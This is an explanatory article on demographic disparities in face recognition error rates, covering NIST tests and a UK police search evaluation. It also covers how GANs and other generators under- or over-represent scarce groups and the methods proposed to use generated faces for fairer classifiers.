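Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Every algorithm processed the same NIST photographs, so the high rates from other algorithms cannot be due simply to East Asian faces being harder to tell apart or to worse photographs of them. The difference must come from how the developers built their algorithms, perhaps because developers in China train on more East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough indication of who is in its training data.

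Older results fit this explanation. Cavazos and colleagues describe a 2011 comparison in which a combination of eight Western algorithms was more accurate on Caucasian faces, while a combination of five East Asian algorithms was more accurate on East Asian faces. They also describe an early experiment that varied the training data directly and found that small neural networks were better at recognising faces from whichever of the two groups made up most of their training set.

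A developer's location is only a proxy for its training data, which NIST did not see. Grother and colleagues trained no algorithms and did not try to establish causes. Developers in China may also test mainly on East Asian faces and release the version that does best on them, which could produce the same pattern even if they trained on the same photographs as developers elsewhere. Their training methods may differ too. But controlled experiments have shown that networks do worse on a category when it is missing from training, so the make-up of the training data probably explains at least part of the pattern.

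### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

NIST's tests continue under the name FRTE, and the best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the leading verification algorithm on mugshots in March 2026 rejected 1 in 500 same-person pairs at a threshold that accepts 1 in a million different-person pairs. In 2025, the best search algorithm missed about 1 in 2,000 people in a collection of 1.6 million mugshots, and wrongly returned a match in about 1 in 300 searches for people not in it. Harder photographs still cause many more errors. A leading algorithm missed about 1 in 30 when it searched visa portraits for faces photographed at a kiosk.

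NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency measures false matches by group. It divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and compares high-quality portraits of different people from the same group. Each algorithm has a single threshold, set to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. The Federation of American Scientists reports these ratios from NIST's table of March 2025:

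| Groups compared | Algorithms | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | Best | 358 |
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | Best | 17 |
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | Average of top ten | 23 |
| Women and men | Average of top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | Average of top ten | 2.9 |

The ratio of 358 compares a rate of about 1 false match in 50 pairs with a rate of about 1 in 15,000. Even the lower rate is above the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, presumably because the overall rate includes pairs of people of different sexes, ages or regions, who are easier to tell apart.

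Comparing the two most extreme of 50 groups exaggerates the typical difference, and small groups give noisy estimates. Photographs from different countries may also differ in lighting and cameras. Some people may appear under two names, so that a correct match counts as a false one. But this can hardly explain a rate of 1 in 50, because two randomly chosen portraits rarely show the same person, even in a badly labelled collection.

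Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that by September 2026 the leading algorithms had changed but differences between groups remained. NIST names underrepresentation in training data as one possible cause but does not estimate how much it contributes.

### Small differences and large ratios

Some researchers consider the problem nearly solved. The computer scientist Xiaoming Liu told Science News that once overall accuracy reaches 99.9%, "there's almost no difference among different groups". *The Critics Were Wrong*, published by the technology think tank ITIF soon after NIST's 2019 study, made a similar case. It pointed to algorithms that falsely matched at most 0.003% of pairs of Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition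 and Demographics* objects that some of NIST's figures look large only in relative terms.

Their critics look at the ratios, and both can be right about the same algorithm. Suppose again that one group's bell curve of similarity scores is half a standard deviation higher than another's, and call the higher one group B. As the threshold becomes stricter, the difference between their false match rates shrinks while the ratio grows:

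| Group A's false match rate | Group B's false match rate | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.054 | 6.4 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00105% | 0.00095 | 10.5 |

A vendor that improves its algorithm can set a stricter threshold, so fewer people in both groups are falsely matched even as the reported ratio between the groups rises.

Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the use. A stranger who picks up a phone gets only a few attempts to unlock it, so a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable. A search makes many comparisons. If each comparison has an independent false match rate $f$, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ people is

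$$1-(1-f)^N$$

When a photograph is searched against $N=1{,}000$ people from the same group as the person pictured, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison gives a 1% chance of a false match, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 63% chance. Both rates mean at least 99.9% accuracy on single comparisons. NIST notes that some search algorithms work differently, so this formula does not apply to all of them.

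Liu's claim is too strong even in absolute terms if it is meant to cover every group. At NIST's threshold in 2025, the best algorithm wrongly matched about 2% of pairs of West African women over 65. Differences between groups also tend to grow when recognition is harder. Cavazos and colleagues found larger accuracy gaps on more difficult pairs when they tested one older algorithm and three deep networks on East Asian and Caucasian faces.

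The trend is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists found that some companies had reduced both the differences and the ratios within two or three years of their first NIST evaluation. Others reduced only the differences, and for some the ratios increased. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company sees ratios of only about 1.5 between racial groups, but this figure comes from a private conversation and outsiders cannot check it. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research showing that no single fairness measure is reliable enough to assess these systems.

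### Police face search in the UK

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec software that British police use to identify suspects from photographs. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It placed their portraits among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with about equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

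When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%, so there was almost no room for a gap between groups. The gap appeared in 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. This table gives the percentage of these searches that returned somebody anyway, along with the percentage of the other searches that still found the right person:

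| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for White volunteers. This ratio is very uncertain because the White rate probably reflects a single false match, and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4, but the difference was 39 percentage points, compared with 5 at 0.80. A ratio quoted without its threshold, like Klare's 1.5, is therefore hard to interpret.

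The average for Black volunteers also combines very different rates for men and women. At 0.80, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most false matches without retraining, but lowered the rate of finding the right person by 1.6 percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the rate of correct matches now differed between groups, with the software finding 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The Home Office reports that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which on the laboratory's figures implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

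The mix of people police search for also affects who is wrongly returned. The laboratory reweighted its searches at the 0.70 threshold to match arrest numbers. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results, while White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong people. These figures come from a database with equal numbers from each group, so the shares in the real database will differ. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly clearer than CCTV footage, so errors could be more common in actual investigations.

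The Home Office's Cognitec software dated from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that in NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for the group it performed worst on, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. Since 2020 Cognitec has also replaced the component that finds the face in a picture, so new training data is not the only possible reason for the improvement.

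The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the algorithm was highly accurate at some settings, with no significant variation between groups. In 2019, Grother and colleagues had listed Idemia among the few developers whose search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. They pointed out that a search algorithm can reduce such differences by using the faces in its database, which is not possible when verifying a single pair. Idemia's good results may therefore owe little to more diverse training photographs.

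## What GANs generate when a group is scarce in their training data

Some GANs have generated a smaller share of faces from a scarce group than their training set contained, although in theory a GAN reproduces the proportions of its training data. Others have kept the group's share almost exactly. A developer who wants to add generated faces of a scarce group needs to know which result to expect.

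### Mode collapse

The photographs in a training set form clusters of similar images, called modes. Mode collapse is a generator's failure to produce some of them. The GAN objective does little to prevent this, because the only term the generator can influence is an average over generated images. An image that looks fake raises the generator's loss, but a kind of photograph the generator never produces does not enter the average. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inclusive GAN* that training pulls every generated image towards some cluster of real ones without ensuring that every cluster attracts a generated image.

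The discriminator can penalise a generator only indirectly for omitting a group, and the penalty is weaker for smaller groups. If 2% of the photographs show a certain group, and a generator leaves this group out but copies everything else perfectly, the best possible discriminator could tell real from generated images 51% of the time, given equal numbers of each. That is one percentage point better than guessing. If the group made up 20% of the photographs, the discriminator could be right 60% of the time. A real discriminator has limited capacity and may never detect the smaller difference.

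Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, on 30,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA. They searched for the latent vector that best reproduced each real photograph and measured how close the match was. The matches were worse for attributes that were rare or that varied a lot in appearance, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across 40 attributes. Scarcity makes collapse more likely, but collapse can also happen without it. StyleGAN2 produced only 940 of 1,000 three-digit combinations, even though all of them were equally common in its training data.

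### GANs trained on engineering professors

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at leading US universities and reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained two GANs, DCGAN and ProGAN, for 50 passes through these images. DCGAN is a simple early design, while ProGAN learns to generate small images first and adds detail in stages. Online annotators then judged 50 real headshots and 150 images from each GAN, and a majority vote decided each label.

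Annotators saw mostly feminine features in 20% of the real headshots and 6.67% of DCGAN's images. They saw non-white skin in 24% of the real headshots, 1.33% of DCGAN's images and 11.33% of ProGAN's. Matching the real share would have taken 36 non-white faces in 150 images. DCGAN produced 2, a drop far too large to be chance. ProGAN produced 17, which is less conclusive because the real share is a rough estimate based on 12 of 50 faces. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for ProGAN's drop, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.014.

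Some of the faces that seemed to be missing may only have been hard to recognise. Annotators agreed less about DCGAN's female and non-white faces than about its male and white ones, so they may have mistaken some blurred women for men. The researchers also ran Microsoft's gender classifier on 5,000 images from each source. By this count, the share of female faces fell from 16.5% to 11.8% with DCGAN and by only 1.7 percentage points with ProGAN.

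Longer training alone does not seem to prevent the loss. For *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), Jain, Manikonda and colleagues trained DCGAN for 925 passes on 13,634 photographs of engineering researchers. The share of faces that annotators considered female still fell from 16.67% in the real photographs to 5.08% in the generated images, and the share considered non-white fell from 30.91% to 13.56%. Annotators labelled only about 60 images of each kind, so the 5.08% represents three faces.

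In the 2020 study, the researchers also trained CycleGAN, a GAN for image-to-image translation, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. The paper includes examples but no count of how often this happened. CycleGAN was translating towards a mostly white and male set of photographs, whereas a developer adding a scarce group would do the reverse. Still, the result shows that starting from a real photograph does not ensure that the person's features are kept.

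### A generator that kept the shares

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, varied the training data directly. They drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces and the rest white, and trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small datasets, on each. They also studied a generator trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality photographs from Flickr that is a common choice for training face generators. Annotators labelled 1,000 images from each generator. Among the faces that they labelled Black or white, the shares of Black faces were:

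| Training set | Black share in training (%) | Black share generated (%) | 95% interval (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, mostly white | 20 | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| FairFace, equal | 50 | 51.3 | 3.7 |
| FairFace, mostly Black | 80 | 78.4 | 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The intervals allow for a small loss, but rule out one close to DCGAN's. The FairFace comparison omits about a third of the generated faces, which annotators labelled as neither Black nor white or could not classify. If one group's faces were unclear more often than the other's, its share in the table would be wrong.

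### Why the two results differ

Neither scarcity alone nor the total amount of data explains the difference. The engineering headshots included roughly 4,100 photographs of non-white people, about 24% of the set, while the mostly white FairFace set had only 2,400 Black faces. The FairFace generators kept the racial shares of their training data even though they trained on 12,000 photographs each, fewer than the 17,245 headshots.

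The architecture and the length of training are better explanations. StyleGAN2-ADA is a much stronger design than DCGAN, and it randomly alters the images shown to the discriminator, which stops it from memorising a small dataset. Maluleke and colleagues also showed each network 25 million training images, counting repeats, about 29 times as many as the network trained on the professors' headshots was shown in 50 passes. The 2018 DCGAN was shown about 12.6 million and still lost women and non-white faces, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the length of training.

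A comparison on shared data also points to the type of generator. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained several generators on CelebA and used one classifier to label both real and generated images. They measured the shift in each attribute $C$ as

$$B_{\text{shift}}(C)=|P_{\text{gen}}(C)-P_{\text{real}}(C)|$$

where each $P$ is the share of images that the classifier labels with the attribute. BigGAN, a large GAN, had considerably bigger shifts than a large diffusion model, although their image quality was similar. A smaller diffusion model shifted about as much as BigGAN. Because the measure ignores the direction of each shift, it cannot show whether rare attributes lost more than common ones.

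Part of the disagreement may also come from how faces are classified. For the large diffusion model, the average shift was at least 3.25 percentage points for attributes that vary by degree, such as "young" or "big nose", but only 0.71 for clearer ones such as "eyeglasses". Many faces lie close to the classifier's borderline between young and old, so a slight change in all the generated faces moves many of them across it. Whether skin is white may also be a borderline judgement. In *Imagining an Engineer*, agreement between annotators was 0.77 for gender but only 0.33 for skin colour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A GAN that slightly lightened or blurred every face could then appear to have left out many non-white people.

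GANs probably amplify an imbalance in their training data if they are weak or briefly trained, and roughly preserve it if they are strong. Even a strong GAN therefore generates few images of a scarce group, and whether it preserves the group's share depends on how the developer draws images from the finished generator.

### Truncation

StyleGAN2 first converts the latent vector into a second vector $w$, from which it builds the image. Truncation moves $w$ towards its average $\bar w$:

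$$w'=\bar w+\gamma\,(w-\bar w)$$

At $\gamma=1$ images are untruncated, and at $\gamma=0$ every image is the same average face. Intermediate values give cleaner images because the generator was trained most on faces near the average. In Maluleke and colleagues' tests, annotators preferred images made at $\gamma=0.5$ to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

Truncation moves generated faces toward the average face, which resembles the majority, so minority faces become rarer or disappear. The generator trained on FFHQ produced 4% Black faces without truncation and 0% at $\gamma=0.5$. Conversely, the generator trained on 80% Black faces produced an even larger majority of Black faces as truncation increased.

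A simplified model shows why the loss is so steep. Suppose that apparent race depended on a single direction in the space of $w$, that values along it followed a bell curve, and that a face looked Black if its value was more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, as 4% of faces would be. Truncation to 0.5 halves every distance from the average, so a face would still look Black only if it started more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 in 4,300 does. In the same model, a group with a 20% share would drop to about 5%.

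Selecting images by quality could have a similar effect. Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) ranked 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces by an automatic quality score in *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods*. The top 50 were mostly white men, and the bottom 50 were mostly children of colour. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring images would discard many of the faces the training set most needed.

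### Image quality by group

A generator can preserve a group's share of the training data in its output and still produce poor images of that group. Maluleke and colleagues took 3,000 images from their three FairFace generators, asked annotators which image in a pair was more likely to be fake, and combined 54,000 such comparisons into one ranking. The perceived quality of a group's faces rose with the group's share of the training data. After an adjustment for how many Black faces each generator was expected to produce, 45% of the 50 best Black faces came from the generator trained on 80% Black faces, and 17% from the one trained on 20%. For the 50 best white faces, the corresponding figures were 42% and 22%. The generators differed little among the best 500 faces of each group, so the advantage was mainly in the very best images.

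White faces also ranked higher than Black faces overall, whatever the training mix. The generators may not be the cause, because annotators also preferred the white face in 55.2% of pairs, with a margin of 2.3 points, when they compared real photographs from FairFace. The photographs of Black people may be of lower quality, or the annotators may have been biased towards white faces.

### Detecting a missing group

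Researchers usually judge generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a standard network extracts from real and generated images. If the features have mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for real images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for generated ones, then

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. If a generator drops a group that makes up 4% of the data, the overall mean moves by only 4% of the distance between that group's mean and everyone else's. The first term of FID squares this shift, leaving 0.16% of the squared distance, so a generator can still have an excellent FID after losing a small group completely.

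*A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data* (Liu, 2023) tested FID and four other measures of variety by removing classes one at a time from a set of object photographs and a set of handwritten digits, each with ten classes. No measure was reliable on both sets. Three, including FID, did not detect the loss of objects until at least six classes were gone. A fourth worked on objects but detected no loss of digits until only one digit was left, and the fifth was inconsistent on both. The study did not use faces, but the measures would probably do no better on them, because groups of faces overlap more than digits do. Counting generated faces by group is more direct, though the count depends on who or what assigns the labels.

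### Repairs to the generator

The simplest repair in principle is to give scarce images more weight in training, but this normally requires group labels. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, replace the labels with a small balanced reference set. They train a classifier to tell whether an image comes from the reference set or from the large biased one. If $c(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from the reference set, its weight is

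$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)}=\frac{p(\text{biased})}{p(\text{reference})}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where the first fraction corrects for how often the classifier sees each set. If the biased set is 90% women and the reference set 50%, the ideal weights are 0.56 for each woman and 5 for each man.

Choi and colleagues tested this 90/10 split with BigGAN on CelebA. One batch of 100 generated faces had 52 women and 48 men, and the distance from an equal split was on average 49.3% smaller than with unweighted training. Image quality fell slightly. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the GAN also needed the biased data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the additional men vary less than the women, because the GAN learned from fewer photographs of men. The method therefore corrects a group's share of the generated images without adding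 the variety within the group that a face verification network needs most.

*Inclusive GAN* acts on mode collapse itself. It reverses the matching, so that every real photograph must have a generated image near it. For real images $x$, a large pool of latent vectors $z_i$ and a network $F$ that extracts features, the added loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_i\lVert F(G(z_i))-F(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

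At regular intervals, the method finds the generated image closest to each photograph, and training then pulls the two together. A developer can apply the loss to every photograph or only to a chosen group. Yu and colleagues report recall, roughly the share of real images that lie within the range of the generated ones, for photographs the GAN had not seen:

| Group (share of training set) | StyleGAN2 | Loss on all images | Loss on the group only |
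|---|---|---|---|
| People with eyeglasses (6%) | 0.589 | 0.708 | 0.892 |
| Bald people (2%) | 0.424 | 0.670 | 0.810 |

The loss worsened FID over the whole dataset, raising it from 9.49 to 11.28 when applied to all images and to between 13 and 15 when applied to one group. Recall measures whether the generator can make bald people, but not how often it does. The researchers chose their groups by attributes such as eyeglasses and baldness, so the method's effect on racial groups is unknown.

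A third approach trains a separate GAN for each group, so a developer can generate as many images of each as needed. In *Demographic Bias Effects on Face Image Synthesis*, Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues formed the groups either from labels or by automatically clustering the embeddings of a face recognition network. Clustering improved the FID on FFHQ from 8.04 for a single GAN to 7.39, but barely changed it on a second dataset. The largest groups had the best scores, as expected when each GAN learns only from its own group. Clustering can also miss the groups that most need help. None of the eight clusters the researchers named in FFHQ was a group of Black people, and one cluster mixed Asian men with children.

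Developers can also steer an unchanged generator by choosing latent vectors near those that produce faces of the scarce group, as Maragkoudakis and colleagues did for age and gender.

### Private generators

Medical and biometric data often require a generator that does not reveal whose photographs it learned from. Differential privacy guarantees this by limiting the influence of any one photograph. If $X$ and $X'$ are training sets that differ in a single image, a private training method $M$ must satisfy

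$$P(M(X)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(X')\in S)+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $S$, where $\delta$ is a very small allowance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. In practice, training caps each photograph's effect on the network and adds random noise, which could easily drown out a pattern that appears in only a few photographs.

*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026) tested whether scarce groups lose most when classifiers are trained on generated images and evaluated on real ones. The study used latent diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step from a compressed representation. These models have no discriminator, so mode collapse of the kind found in GANs was not the issue. The generator was told to produce labels in the same proportions as in the real data, so the study measures how useful each group's images were rather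 than how many there were.

On FairFace with $\varepsilon=10$, the weaker privacy setting, classifiers lost more accuracy on scarcer groups (a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share and its loss). On CelebA the correlation was only −0.08, so scarcity does not explain the losses in general. The correlation on FairFace also disappeared at $\varepsilon=1$, probably because performance on almost every group had fallen nearly to the level of guessing. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.514, compared with 0.872 without privacy and 0.5 for guessing.

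### Training on earlier models' output

Generated faces end up on the web, where the developers of the next generator may collect them, so small losses in a group's share can accumulate. If each generator reduced a group's share by a tenth, a 20% share would fall to about 7% after ten rounds. Even without a consistent bias, a group's share drifts at random from one finite sample to the next, and a group that vanishes from the data cannot return unless someone adds new photographs.

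Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated chains of models in which each generator learned from the previous generator's images and each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. On CelebA, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Groups also lost representation in chains that started from unbiased data. These chains are close to a worst case, because developers would usually mix in new photographs.

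How quickly bias grows depends on the model. *Data Feedback Loops* links the growth to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. By that criterion, a generator that preserves group shares, as StyleGAN2-ADA did, should be much safer to reuse than DCGAN. The usual quality measures may not reveal the growing bias. In language models trained repeatedly on generated text, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that demographic disparities grew even as the standard measure of text prediction improved.

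Wyllie and colleagues propose filling each training batch according to quotas for every combination of label and group. In their simulations, this reduced the harm to minority groups. The method requires a classifier to assign the generated images to groups. It can only select from images that the previous generator still produces, so a developer has to apply it before a group disappears.

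## GAN images for fairer attribute classifiers

Generated images are easiest to use in attribute classification, because each one needs only a correct label. Most experiments use CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and compare men with women according to its "male" label. The usual problem is that gender correlates with another label, rather than a shortage of men or women. For example, 97% of the photographs labelled as showing earrings are of women. A GAN trained on these photographs tends to reproduce the correlation, so researchers have to steer it towards rare combinations, such as men with earrings.

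### Pairing images in latent space

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky generate pairs of images. The two images in a pair should have the same target attribute, such as a smile, but one should show a woman and the other a man. Across many pairs, gender then does not predict whether someone is smiling.

The method needs only one GAN, trained on the unaltered, biased photographs. The researchers generated 10,000 images from random latent vectors and labelled them with ordinary classifiers trained on CelebA. They then fitted a flat boundary in latent space between the vectors that produce smiling and unsmiling faces, and another between those that produce women and men. Each boundary gives every latent vector $z$ a score, $w_t\cdot z+b_t$ for the target (smiling) and $w_g\cdot z+b_g$ for the group (gender), where $w_t$ and $w_g$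 are directions of length 1 and $b_t$ and $b_g$ are constants. The sign of a score shows which side of the boundary the vector is on, and its size is the distance to the boundary.

For each new $z$ they compute a partner $z'$ with the opposite group score and the same target score. Many vectors meet both conditions, and the one nearest to $z$ is

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,(w_g\cdot z+b_g)}{1-(w_g\cdot w_t)^2}\,\bigl(w_g-(w_g\cdot w_t)\,w_t\bigr)$$

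The vector in the last bracket is the group direction minus its component along the target direction, so moving along this vector does not change the target score. The fraction sets how far to move.

A two-dimensional example shows why the correction matters. Let the group direction be $(1,0)$, the target direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and both constants zero. The vector $z=(2,1)$ has a group score of 2 and a target score of $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. The two directions have a product of 0.6, so the formula gives

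$$z'=(2,1)-\frac{2\times2}{0.64}\,(0.64,\,-0.48)=(-2,\,4)$$

The group score is now −2 and the target score is still 2. Simply reflecting $z$ across the group boundary would give $(-2,1)$, whose target score is −0.4, so changing the gender would also have removed the smile.

Keeping the target score fixed requires a move of 5 units here, compared with 4 for the simple reflection. If the dot product of the two directions were 0.95, the move would be almost 13 units. When attributes are strongly correlated, $z'$ can therefore land in parts of latent space that were rarely sampled in the GAN's training, where its images may be poor.

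Both images in a pair get the label that the ordinary classifier assigned to the first one. The second image more often shows a rare combination, on which that classifier is less reliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried discarding pairs when the classifier labelled the two images differently, and taking labels from the latent boundary instead. These alternatives raised the difference in equality of opportunity (DEO) from 16.1 points to 17.4 and 18.1, respectively.

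### What the pairs changed on CelebA

The researchers trained one classifier per attribute on 162,770 real photographs from CelebA (whose size the paper misprints as 2,022,599 images) and 160,000 generated pairs. They compared each classifier with one trained on the real photographs alone. They sorted 26 attributes by the quality of their labels. Six, such as "big nose", had inconsistent labels. For another six, the annotators seemed to apply different standards to men and women; some men labelled "young", for example, looked older than women labelled "not young". The annotators appeared to apply the same standard to both for the other 14, which makes those attributes the best test of the method. Accuracy here means average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the attribute above those without it.

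| Attributes | Average precision, real only | With pairs | DEO, real only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent labels | 66.3 | 65.2 | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Gender-dependent labels | 78.6 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Gender-independent labels | 83.9 | 83.0 | 16.7 | 13.9 |

For the gender-independent attributes, the 95% intervals for DEO were 11.7 to 21.7 points with real images only and 8.7 to 19.1 with pairs. Although these intervals overlap heavily, the improvement is probably real, because both classifiers were tested on the same photographs and DEO fell for 21 of the 26 attributes. Earrings, bags under the eyes and grey hair accounted for nearly two thirds of the total reduction across the 14 gender-independent attributes. Average precision fell for all 26 attributes, usually by less than a point or two.

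When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the first image of each pair to the real photographs, leaving out its partner, DEO on validation images was 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 with both images. This was also worse than with no generated images. Ordinary GAN output therefore made the classifier less fair, and the benefit came from balancing the combinations. Possible reasons for the harm are flawed images, wrong labels and a stronger correlation in the GAN's output than in the photographs.

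### Failure at high skew

The method works worst where the imbalance is largest. Ramaswamy and colleagues measure skew as the share of an attribute's positive images that come from the gender with more of them. They compared their pairs with domain-independent training, a method without generated images that learns a separate classifier for each gender on top of shared features:

| Skew of attribute | DEO, separate classifiers | DEO, generated pairs |
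|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate (below 0.7) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| High | 14.9 | 23.9 |

The researchers also varied skew for a single attribute, high cheekbones, retraining the GAN each time. With equal numbers of men and women among the positive images, the pairs lowered DEO from 7.0 to 6.6. At a skew of 0.9, the pairs raised it from 31.3 to 32.9. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the pairs had almost no effect at any level of skew in this controlled test.

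One likely reason is that the GAN and the boundaries learn from the same few examples as the classifier. The latent boundary for earrings ranked generated women fairly well, with an average precision of 57, but its average precision for men was only 3. An ordinary classifier's score for arched eyebrows, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.41 between the two images of a pair when the partner was meant to be a man with arched eyebrows, a combination found in 2.3% of the training photographs. It changed by only 0.09 when the partner was meant to be a woman without them. The larger change means that either the partner often lost the attribute or the classifier failed to recognise it on a man. But earrings had one of the largest improvements in DEO over real images alone, so poor boundaries are not the whole explanation.

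Simple reweighting is also a strong alternative. It reached a DEO of 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the pairs, but lost 1.9 points of average precision. By another of the paper's measures, it overcorrected and produced a bias in the opposite direction.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted separate target boundaries for men and women, DEO on the gender-dependent attributes fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points on validation images, with no loss of average precision. Making partners for real photographs rather than for generated ones brought no clear gain. The method needs very few gender labels, because it uses them only to fit the group boundary. In a test on four attributes, DEO was 11.1 points with 10 labelled images and 9.6 with all 162,770, a difference within the margin of error.

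### Changing the group in a real photograph

In *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) used StarGAN, an image-to-image GAN, to copy each real photograph with the person's gender changed. The copy keeps the original label for the target attribute. For example, each photograph of a smiling woman gains a copy showing a smiling man, so the combined set has equal numbers of men and women for each label.

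The generator's loss has three parts. The first rewards copies that the discriminator classifies as real photographs, and the second rewards copies that a classifier assigns to the new gender. The third penalises any difference between the original photograph and the copy after it is changed back to the original gender, which discourages unnecessary alterations. None of the three uses the target label, so the loss doesn't directly check that a smiling person is still smiling after the change. When the researchers balanced gender and age together, each photograph needed three copies.

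After training, the system can also compare its prediction for a new photograph with its predictions for copies of that photograph, and decline to answer if they disagree. Refusals may be acceptable if a person can review those cases, but a group with more refusals would have to wait more often.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduced this method for a smile classifier and compared it with their own, which uses latent-space pairs. With their method, the average difference in false negative rates among four groups defined by age and gender was 37% smaller than with the reproduced one, and the difference in false positive rates was half as large. Researchers comparing their own method with another usually tune their own more carefully, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

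### Generating the label with the image

Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) changed the GAN itself in *Fairness GAN*. Their generator takes a group and a latent vector and produces both an image and its label. They added a classifier to the usual discriminator, training it to predict the group from the label alone and training the generator to make it fail. If the generator succeeds completely, the generated labels are independent of the group. A second version applies this objective only to positive labels, which corresponds to equality of opportunity.

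They tested it on CelebA's "attractive" label, as a stand-in for a human decision such as whom to hire. The classifiers learned either from real photographs or from generated images alone, and made these percentages of errors on real ones:

| Training images | False negatives, women | False negatives, men | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12.1 | 42.2 | 20.2 |
| Generated, first version | 18.2 | 40.7 | 29.1 |
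| Generated, second version | 21.2 | 43.7 | 26.6 |

The paper reports that DEO fell from 29.1 points to 22.5 with both versions, although the real-image rates in the table imply a starting value of 30.1. With the second version, false negatives became more common for both genders, and the gap narrowed only because women's results worsened more, which is known as levelling down. The same happened when Sattigeri and colleagues compared darker with lighter skin. False negatives rose in both groups, and overall error rose from 19.5% to 32.4%. Some of this loss probably comes from training on generated images alone, rather than from the fairness term.

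After the generator was trained for equality of opportunity, the average generated face labelled "dark" and "attractive" was slightly lighter than the average face labelled "light" and "attractive". The generator had made the groups more equal partly by removing the difference in skin tone, so its images are of little use for training a classifier to recognise attributes on darker skin.

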